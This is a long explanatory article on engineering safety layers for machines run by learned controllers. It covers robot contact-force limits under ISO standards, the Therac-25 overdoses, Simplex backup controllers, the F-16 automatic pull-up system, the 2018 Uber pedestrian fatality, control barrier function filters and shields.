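Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, apply this to the UR10e, a robot arm with about 30 kg of moving parts. The standard method counts half the moving mass plus any load, so the effective mass of the empty arm is 15 kg. If the arm traps a hand against a table, the hand can't recoil. Its mass then counts as infinite, and μ is also 15 kg. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and the short-contact limit of 280 newtons, the result is

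v_max = 280 / √(75,000 × 15) = 0.26 metres per second

If the arm keeps pressing for more than half a second, the force limit falls to 140 newtons and the permitted speed falls to 0.13 metres per second.

The same formula limits the effective mass to 4.2 kg at 0.25 metres per second and 140 newtons. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that the final draft of ISO's new standard also had a mode that treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, although heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed.

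Sharp edges need a separate check because pressure is force divided by contact area. If the pressure limit is the stricter one, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed.

The formula is only a rough guide. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two robot arms into a force gauge hundreds of times and found that the impact force could vary by more than 100% with the arm's position (*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2020). The formula overestimated some forces and underestimated others, so engineers still have to measure the forces where the robot will work.

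### Does the limit belong to the robot or its software?

ISO revised its robot standard in February 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO included the existing contact limits, unchanged, in an annex to the standard's second part. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be judged suitable for working with people. For example, an arm that is harmless while holding a sponge may be dangerous with a blade.

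On many robots these limits are adjustable settings. The UR10e's second strictest preset allows 0.75 metres per second and 120 newtons at the tool, and its loosest 5 metres per second and 250 newtons. The arm can therefore move much faster than 0.26 metres per second, and people depend on its safety electronics to measure the speed and enforce the limit. Those electronics can be independent of a learned controller that chooses the movements, but unlike the coating, they are not a fixed layer.

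The 2025 standard also has a category that more closely resembles the coating. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of at most 0.25 metres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. These figures describe what the machine can do "without being limited by robot or safety functions". The Mainz study found no part of the body where 50 newtons caused pain.

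Because a Class I robot can do little harm, the standard accepts less reliable safety functions for it. They need only reach level b on a scale from a to e, whereas those of other robots generally need to reach level d. The same reasoning supports Klein's modest reliability category for a welding filter's electronics.

Even a Class I robot may be able to hurt someone's face. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 0.15 metres per second for a blow to the face. The heaviest Class I robot, with an effective mass of about 5 kg by the same rule, is allowed to move at 0.25 metres per second. The 50-newton limit covers a steady push but not the extra force of an impact.

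### When can a fixed limit work?

A fixed limit can rule out a harm only if it can block the whole harmful range without blocking anything the task needs. The welding filter's coating meets this condition for ultraviolet, which the welder doesn't need. A force limit on a robot that places circuit components weighing a few grams can meet it too, because the task needs very little force.

An arm that lifts 20 kg can't meet the 140-newton limit for force on a trapped hand, because the lift alone takes about 196 newtons.

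A car fails by a much wider margin. For a blow to the chest, *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit of 240 newtons on one square centimetre, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. This gives a permitted speed of 0.50 metres per second for a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg. For a 1,500 kg car, the same formula gives 0.24 metres per second, less than 1 km/h. The limit is for pain, not injury, and a bumper spreads the force over a larger area, so the threshold for injury is higher. But a car at 50 km/h is moving nearly 60 times as fast as the formula allows and can easily kill.

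The car's kinetic energy at that speed is about 145,000 joules, compared with 0.3 joules for the heaviest and fastest Class I robot. No energy limit can make the car harmless and still let it travel at a useful speed. A governor set to 130 km/h prevents crashes at 200 km/h but does not protect a pedestrian from a car travelling at 50 km/h.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that the ranges no longer overlap. For example, a company could deliver parcels with a light robot that travels at walking pace. For a program that acts only on other computers, the nearest equivalent is to restrict its permissions and network access.

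### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced much of the protective hardware in earlier models with software.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment it used a much weaker beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each mode. X-ray treatment needed the strong beam, but that beam could have killed a patient in electron mode. A fixed limit low enough to prevent this would have made X-ray treatment impossible, so the machine needed an interlock,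 a device that blocks the beam unless the other parts are set correctly.

The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. Its hardware could work without the computer, which was added for convenience. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mainly on software for these protections.

That software contained a timing error. After an operator entered the treatment, the program took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the mode within those 8 seconds, one part of the program could miss the change while another moved the turntable to match it. The beam and the turntable were then set for different treatments, and the program did not check for the mismatch.

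Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in this way in March and April 1986. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave low readings. A switching layer that relied on those sensors would have failed too.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. A physicist traced it after noticing that the machine blew fuses when students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error injured nobody.

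The interlocks had also hidden the error. Years of safe treatment on the Therac-20 showed that the software and hardware were safe together, but not that the software was safe alone. Engineers could similarly conclude from a learned controller's good safety record that they can remove its physical limit, when the limit may be the reason for that record. They can reduce this risk by recording every time the limit acts and investigating the cause, as the physicist did with the fuses.

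AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without explaining the figure. Canadian regulators asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses. AECL's final correction plan, in July 1987, included a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

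One programmer wrote the Therac-25's controller by hand over several years, so the accidents are not evidence of how often learned controllers fail. They also do not prove that missing hardware was the only cause. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single fault, and also criticise AECL's failure to follow up on reports, its software engineering and its confidence in its own risk estimates.

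The Therac-20 shows that hardware can make a software error harmless if the hardware doesn't share that error. This should hold whether a person wrote the program or a computer fitted it to data. But the hardware protects only against hazards its designers anticipated, and it has to be independent of the program. Leveson, looking back three decades later in *The Therac-25*, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

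### Do fixed limits waste capability?

Fixed limits can make a robot very slow. Zanella and colleagues calculated the permitted speed of one robot arm, the Franka Emika Panda, under different assumptions:

| What the designer assumes about a collision | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Hits a hand that can recoil | 2.2 m/s |
| Hits a chest that can recoil | 1.5 m/s |
| Hits a face that can recoil | 0.22 m/s |
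| Might hit a face, with the standard's cruder estimate of the robot's mass | 0.15 m/s |
| Might hit a trapped face, with the same estimate | 0.10 m/s |

The first three speeds are averages over many arm positions. A robot that can't tell what it might hit has to keep to one of the last two speeds, even when only a hand is in reach or nobody is nearby.

How much time this adds depends on the job. Suppose a robot moves its gripper 2 metres in each cycle and spends another 5 seconds gripping and releasing parts. At 1.5 metres per second a cycle takes 6.3 seconds, and at 0.10 metres per second it takes 25 seconds. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) notes that a human arm can reach 1.5 metres per second, so a slow robot may hold up the people on the same assembly line.

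Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a different restriction, the common practice of stopping a robot at every touch. Their UR10e robot arm hit three hanging buckets and a force gauge on each run. When they let it continue after contacts whose estimated force was below the limit, the task took 6.3 seconds instead of 21 at 0.4 metres per second, and 8 seconds instead of 14.5 at 0.6. The savings would be much smaller in a factory where the robot rarely touches anyone.

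The measurements also suggest that the standard formula is too cautious on average. It predicted 175 and 210 newtons for a trapped hand at 0.4 metres per second, using two estimates of the arm's effective mass, but the measured force averaged about 117 newtons after a correction for foam on the gauge. The standard deviation was 53 newtons, so some impacts probably still exceeded the 140-newton limit.

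Robots can recover much of the lost speed if they slow down only near people. Svarny and colleagues tracked a worker's body with a camera and let a robot move at up to 1 metre per second, slowing to 0.42 metres per second when the worker came close. This was faster overall than stopping whenever someone approached. But it makes the speed limit a switching layer, and the cameras available in 2019 had no safety certification. In the contact formula, force is proportional to speed, so a robot that fails to detect a person and hits them at ten times the permitted speed applies ten times the permitted force.

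Making the arm lighter or padding it also raises the permitted speed, and neither requires the robot to detect people. Svarny and colleagues calculate that a soft cover on a UR10e raises the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. In their collision tests, padding reduced the force on a freely moving target by about 40%. With a trapped target, they couldn't separate the effect of the padding from the robot's reaction to the collision, so the tests didn't confirm the higher limit.

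## Can a simple backup controller take over in time?

A useful car can go fast enough to kill someone, so fixed physical limits can't make a learned controller harmless. Designers can instead pair the learned controller with a much simpler one that takes over when danger is near. The simple controller has to take over while it can still bring the car back to safety, and whether it does depends largely on how early the system detects the danger.

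The standard design for handing control to a simple backup is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers first used it to test new, complicated controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous.

A Simplex system has a learned controller for normal operation, a backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. The backup may do no more than stop the machine or hold it steady. Its safe set consists of the states from which it can keep the system out of harm. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, describe a version that repeats these steps 20 times a second:

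1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the backup's safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, the monitor rejects the action and the backup takes over.

The backup then starts from a state it can handle, because the monitor checked that state one cycle earlier. If the system begins in the safe set, the same reasoning applies to every later cycle, whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the neural network, but they must trust the sensors, the prediction, the safe set and the backup.

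In the traditional design, the backup kept control once it took over. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues published in 2019, used a neural network as the main controller. It returned control to the network after a recovery and retrained the network when it had proposed unsafe actions. Zheng and colleagues now propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots).

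### How much time does the backup need?

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the delay before the brakes act, the car stops after a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

| Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance to stop |
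|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 33 m |
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 35 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 43 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 53 m |

The delay includes the time to sense the obstacle, recognise it, switch controllers and build up brake pressure. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the process has to begin at least 35 metres from the obstacle, and with 0.5 seconds, at least 43 metres.

Detection, switching and recovery must all finish before harm occurs. Detection and switching must finish even earlier, while the system is still in the backup's safe set. In this example, the car leaves the safe set 33 metres from the obstacle, and after that even perfect braking is too late. A welding filter also takes time to switch, but if it darkens slightly late, it lets in only a brief flash.

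If the car's sensors can recognise an obstacle only within 40 metres, the car has 0.33 seconds before it must brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop even without a delay, so no monitor could be fast enough. Slowing to 15 metres per second would solve this, because the car could then stop in 28 metres and would have about 0.8 seconds before it must brake.

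### How do engineers find the safe set?

For the braking car, the formula gives the safe set, which contains every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still stop. Most machines need a more general method for finding the safe set.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number is zero at the state the backup aims for. If engineers can show that the backup lowers the number from every other state below a certain level, the system can't rise above that level while the backup is in control. The states below that level form a level set, and they belong to the safe set as long as none of them is harmful.

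Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pole that a motor balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. Their function combines two angles and the speeds at which they change. A simplified version with only the pole's angle θ, in degrees, and its speed ω, in degrees per second, might be

V = (θ / 10)² + (ω / 50)²

with the boundary at V = 1. A pole that leans 8 degrees but isn't moving has V = 0.64, so the backup can recover it. If the pole leans 8 degrees and is falling at 40 degrees per second, V is 1.28 and the backup may be unable to catch it. A monitor that looked only at the angle would treat both cases alike.

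The other method is forward simulation. Engineers start a model of the machine in some state, run the backup, and check whether the machine recovers without doing harm. A single simulation covers only one starting state, so Jäger and colleagues calculate bounds on all paths that start in a box of states. If all those paths stay within the safety limit and end in a region where a Lyapunov-type proof applies, the program adds the box to the safe set. Otherwise, it splits the box and checks each piece.

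The machine is a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. Analysing one version of the backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but the robot only has to look up the stored results. It keeps a separate safe set for each range of path curvature and uses only those for the bends it may meet during a recovery. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single safe set that has to work for every bend.

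If the safe set is too large, the learned controller can reach states from which the backup cannot recover. Engineers usually choose a cautious estimate that errs toward a smaller set, so the backup will sometimes interrupt a controller that was doing nothing dangerous.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems, each on a single computer board divided into two isolated parts. One part ran a neural network, and the other ran the monitor and backup controller and had sole control of the motors, so a crash or cyber-attack on the neural network's side couldn't directly move the machine. Some hardware faults could still disable both parts because they shared a board.

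In the pendulum experiment, a small network trained in simulation balanced the pole. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards a fall. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The monitor could also switch when the network's commands arrived late, which was a real possibility because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

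However, this monitor checked only the pendulum's present state and skipped the prediction step, so a single bad command could in principle have pushed the pole out of the safe set before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short, their safe set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated recoveries from the edge of the safe set, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and found no state there that the backup couldn't handle. These results are good evidence that the backup can take over in time on a laboratory pendulum, but they don't prove it.

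The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through corridors. Its monitor defined three zones by lidar distance. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one, and stopped the rover in the innermost. When the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds, during which the rover travels 30 centimetres at top speed.

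The researchers made the side zones smaller than braking from full speed would require, because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only about 2 metres wide. They reasoned that smaller zones would be enough because the network couldn't normally command more than 1 metre per second. In another test, they simulated a cyber-attack that doubled this limit. The rover still finished that run without a collision, and the zones cut its speed in the bends.

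### What happens when the model is wrong?

Jäger and colleagues tested how well the Simplex guarantee holds on a real robot. They injected faults into the main controller, for example by reversing its steering, and measured how far the robot strayed before the backup recovered it. They also varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the range of largest deviations across backups and paths. The limit on deviation was 1 metre.

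| Look-ahead | Simulation using the same model as the monitor | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.96–0.98 m | 1.8–3.3 m | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.0–1.2 m | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.67–0.81 m | 0.62–1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.40–0.47 m | 0.42–0.68 m |

In the matched simulation, looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, as the theory predicts. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray more than 5 metres in every configuration. The model left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot was sometimes beyond recovery while the monitor still predicted it was safe.

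A longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for such errors. Only the longest, 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every hardware test. The researchers found this value by experiment, so it lacks the mathematical guarantee of the original design. They suggest adding slip and motor delays to the model so that engineers can calculate the margin instead.

Some of the hardware tests used two backups, one with a larger safe set and one that recovered faster. In the matched simulation, this combination let the main controller stray further on average before a backup had to act. On the real robot with a 0.5-second look-ahead, it was the only arrangement that broke the 1-metre limit, in 3 of its 43 interventions. A more elaborate backup can therefore give the learned controller more freedom but also make the system more sensitive to model errors.

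Finally, the researchers let a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track. The network had learned by imitating recordings of a person steering the robot. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most, excluding interventions at the start and end caused by breaks in the planned path. These results are encouraging, but the network drove well and nobody measured how far it would have strayed without the backup, so the fault tests are stronger evidence of what the backup can prevent.

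The monitor itself needed little computing time. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of a cycle of 50 milliseconds.

### When should the learned controller get control back?

If the monitor returned control to the learned controller as soon as the system re-entered the safe set, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. Suppose a faulty learned controller drives the system out of the safe set in 0.1 seconds and the backup takes another 0.1 seconds to bring it back. Control would then switch ten times a second, which could wear out the motors or make the machine unstable.

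Designers prevent this with a margin called hysteresis. On the pendulum, the backup took over when V reached 1 and kept control until V fell below 0.1. V depends on the square of the distance from balance, so the pole had to come back to about a third of the distance at which the backup took over.

Jäger and colleagues also returned control only inside a smaller region. They tried return thresholds at 80%, 90% and 100% of that region's level and found no consistent difference, probably because the region was already well inside the safe set. The margin's size therefore matters most when the return threshold is close to the switching boundary.

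A minimum waiting time, like the delay before a welding filter clears, can serve the same purpose, but a fixed wait suits some recoveries better than others. With the 0.75-second look-ahead and a single backup, the average intervention on Jäger's robot lasted from 2 to 13 seconds, depending on the backup and the bend.

Neither method checks whether the learned controller has recovered from its fault. If the fault remains, the controller may drive the system back to the boundary, and the backup will have to take over again. After a full stop, Nesti's rover waited for a person to approve the return to the learned controller. This is safer for one rover in a corridor than for a large fleet, where many machines could need approval at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

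### The automatic pull-up on the F-16

Fighter jets provide field evidence that an automatic backup can take over at the last moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It backs up a human pilot, not a learned controller, but its task is similar because it has to save the aircraft when a capable controller that nobody can verify fails.

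Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that predicts whether an aircraft will hit the ground by combining its position and performance with a digital terrain map. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, even if the pilot is unconscious. In one case, a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn, and the system had already started the recovery when he regained consciousness and pulled harder himself.

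The system avoids needless interventions by waiting until the last instant to pull up. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that reacted to every steep descent would constantly interrupt them. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will nearly always pull up first. Pilots can also override the system.

A backup controller that waits until the last moment to take over has little room for delay. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second. If rolling the wings level takes a second, the aircraft loses 100 metres of height, and pulling out at 5 g takes about 140 metres more. The controller would have to act at about 240 metres, and every extra tenth of a second would add 10 metres to that height.

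Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, the highest count so far. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither count is dated, but the lower one is probably older. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 560.

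Aviation Week (2026) reports plans to fit the ground collision avoidance system to the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get it too.

The counts of saves don't give a success rate because they leave out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The F-16's system also has an easier task than a car's. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is rarely dangerous. A car's system has to recognise people who may change direction, and braking hard can cause a crash behind the car.

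### The Uber test car

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated system was driving. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber's software also suppressed its own emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US accident investigators, reconstructs what the software did:

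| Time before impact | Software's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | Changes back to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

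Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at almost exactly 20 metres per second for most of this time. By the earlier calculation, a backup with a delay of 0.1 seconds would have needed 35 metres to stop it. The car was that far from her about 1.9 seconds before impact, 0.7 seconds before the software recognised the emergency. The car had detected her more than 100 metres away, so it could have stopped well short of her if its software had interpreted the readings correctly.

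Braking at 1.2 seconds could have reduced the harm. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the software's maximum, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped much less.

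Once the second had passed, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software planned a gentle slowdown. Uber was relying on the human operator to handle emergencies, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

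Volvo later simulated its factory system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, too late to stop, but slowing the car usually gave her time to get out of its way. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed track, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

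### Why do people switch backups off?

Uber suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms. A test car that brakes hard for nothing annoys its passengers and may cause a rear-end collision, and engineers see these problems long before the backup prevents a death. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber had combined the suppression with a rule that the car must not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and had too little other protection.

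The factory braking, by contrast, was off because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequency and setting priorities between the two systems. Designers who plan to keep an existing backup can look for such conflicts before they start testing.

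A third reason is that people expect a human to step in. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and get worse at noticing failures as they become rarer. An operator may therefore be least ready to act when the learned controller has been working well for months.

The backup's independence also matters, because a backup that relies on the learned controller's perception will usually share its mistakes. The Volvo system had its own camera and radar, so it might have recognised the pedestrian when Uber's software did not. The backup on Nesti's rover was also independent to some extent, since it used lidar distances without a neural network to interpret them.

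Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the factory braking on, two operators in each car and no suppression. It reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms. At 25 mph (11 metres per second), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in about 22 metres, even if it waits one second before braking. At 20 metres per second, it would need 33 metres with no delay. Designers who need time to rule out false alarms can therefore slow the machine down and leave the backup on.

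## Can a fixed rule correct every action?

A safety filter intervenes less than a backup controller, which takes over completely when danger is near. The filter checks each action that the learned controller proposes, allows it if it satisfies a fixed rule, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does.

The rule usually relies on a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the machine, such as its position. Engineers choose h so that it is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The rule is then

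dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to danger it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule therefore stays safe.

If the learned controller proposes the action p, the safety filter picks the action u that solves

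minimise ‖u − p‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

If p already obeys the rule, the answer is p itself.

### A robot approaching a wall

A robot is 5 metres from a wall and has to stay at least 1 metre away. If d is the distance, engineers can use h = d − 1, which is 4 at the moment. When the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 1 per second, the rule becomes

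v ≤ α × (d − 1) = 4 metres per second

The safety filter limits the controller to 4 metres per second, so it reduces a request for 6 to 4 and leaves a request for 3 unchanged. The limit falls to 2 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, and to zero at 1 metre.

The correction affects only the part of the motion that matters. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula for robots that follow velocity commands directly. If a is the gradient of h (the direction in which h rises fastest) and b = −α × h, an action that breaks the rule becomes

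u = p + (b − a·p) × a / ‖a‖²

If a robot heads towards the wall at 6 metres per second while moving sideways at 2, the rule reduces its speed towards the wall to 4 and leaves its sideways speed unchanged. The check takes very little time because the computer only evaluates a formula.

The rule also has to suit the machine's brakes. A robot that follows the speed limit has to slow down at a rate of α² × h, which is 4 metres per second squared at 5 metres from the wall. If an engineer doubled α, the speed limit at that distance would be 8 metres per second, and a robot with the same brakes would need 8 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall.

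Jäger and colleagues say that finding a valid h is still an open problem for complicated machines with limited motors and brakes. They add that several rules can conflict and leave no permitted action. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly. They use these weaknesses to argue for Simplex, although it can also switch too often if it has no margin.

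A safety filter also enforces only the rule somebody wrote down. In simulations by Tsai and Hariri, one of the driving-safety monitors that missed every route fault still intervened about 50 times per run on average.

### What if the distance is wrong?

Suppose the robot's perception system measures the distance to the wall as 8 metres when it is really 5. The safety filter calculates h = 7 and a limit of 7 metres per second, so it allows the requested 6, although the true limit is 4.

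If the error stays at 3 metres, the safety filter slows the robot too late. At a true distance of d metres, the speed limit is d + 2 metres per second. The robot is therefore still moving at 3 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, and it hits the wall at 2 metres per second.

The rule in this example isn't learned, and the computer applied it correctly. But its input may come from a neural network that estimates distance from camera images, and the guarantee applies only to that estimate. A motor too weak to hurt anyone doesn't have this problem, because its limit doesn't depend on such an estimate.

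Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, produced the same kind of failure on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The estimate understated the distance walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with a standard barrier-function filter, and in none of 10 trials with a filter that allowed for the errors.

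Ten trials are few, and if the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one by chance about one time in ten. The simulations are stronger evidence, because the researchers flew a simulated drone 1,000 times for each filter and error level. The standard filter failed in 0.1% of flights with small errors and in 17.7% when the errors were three times as large. Two new filters that allowed for the errors had no failures at either level.

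### Margins, bounds and a second sensor

The simplest remedy is an error margin. If engineers know that the reported distance is wrong by at most 3 metres, they can subtract 3 metres from it. A report of 8 metres then counts as 5, which gives the correct limit of 4 metres per second.

The margin limits the robot even when its perception is right. If the wall is 5 metres away and the robot reports 5, the safety filter treats the distance as 2 metres and allows only 1 metre per second. The robot would stop 4 metres from the wall, so it could never go through a doorway. Better perception allows a smaller margin, which makes the robot more useful.

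Some designs instead look for an action that is safe at every position the robot might be in. This can leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. If the obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, neither steering left nor steering right is safe in both cases. In simulations by Rober and colleagues, robots using these filters were slow to get past an obstacle and sometimes ran out of time.

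One design assumes the worst case for the part of the motion that the controller can't influence and uses the best estimate for the part that it can. A quick calculation can then check whether the chosen action is safe at every possible position. In the drone simulation with larger errors, flights averaged 4.58 seconds with this design and 4.50 seconds with the standard filter, so the extra safety lengthened flights by less than 2%.

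In another version, a neural network supplies the margin. It takes 0.57 milliseconds per step instead of 2.27, but has no formal guarantee. This was the version that passed all ten trials on the real robot, so the best hardware evidence for error margins here comes from a partly learned safety layer.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a controller can keep a machine's true state safe using only an imperfect estimate of that state. The method keeps the estimate inside a region smaller than the safe one, chosen so that the true state must still be safe.

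All these guarantees depend on a trustworthy bound on the error. A manufacturer can measure this bound for a simple distance sensor. For a neural network, engineers have to infer it from tests, and it may not hold in weather or surroundings that the tests didn't include. A network can also miss the wall altogether. Its output then shows open space, so there is no distance to the wall from which to subtract 3 metres.

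A second, simpler sensor can help when the camera network overestimates a distance. An ultrasonic rangefinder, for example, times an echo and needs no training data. The safety filter can use the shorter of the two distances. If the camera network estimates 8 metres and the rangefinder measures 5, the filter uses 5, which gives a speed limit of 4 metres per second.

As with the arc sensors on a welding filter, a second sensor helps most if the two make unrelated errors. But the robot will slow down needlessly whenever either sensor gives too short a distance. A rangefinder can detect something solid ahead but can't distinguish a post from a child about to run, so rules that depend on such differences still need learned perception.

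### Blocking choices in advance

Some controllers choose from a list of actions, such as "left", "right" or "wait", and there may be no sensible way to change an action slightly. Designers can then use a shield, which blocks every choice that would make it impossible to follow a stated rule later.

A delivery robot, for example, must never run out of battery away from its charger. Each move or wait uses one unit of charge. If the robot is 4 steps from the charger with 5 units left, the shield blocks a step farther away. That step would do no immediate harm, but it would leave the robot 5 steps away with 4 units, unable to get back. The shield still allows waiting, because that leaves 4 units for the 4 steps back.

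A computer can work this out before the robot ever moves:

1. List every combination of position and charge, and delete those that break the rule.
2. Delete any combination from which every action could lead to a deleted one.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more disappears.
4. In each remaining combination, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining one.

Here, the remaining combinations are those with at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. The robot only has to look up the permitted actions as it goes.

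The list can become very long. One robot with 50 charge levels on a floor of 20 by 20 squares has 20,000 combinations of position and charge, but two such robots that must avoid each other have 400 million. Continuous quantities such as speed and angle make the list longer still, since designers have to divide them into steps first.

Bloem and colleagues described shields for conventional control programs in 2015. In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. An untrained controller tries many bad actions as it learns, and a shield can block the harmful ones.

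The theory of shields is well developed, but researchers have seldom used them in practice, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper offers software that adds shields to Gymnasium, an interface many training programs already use.

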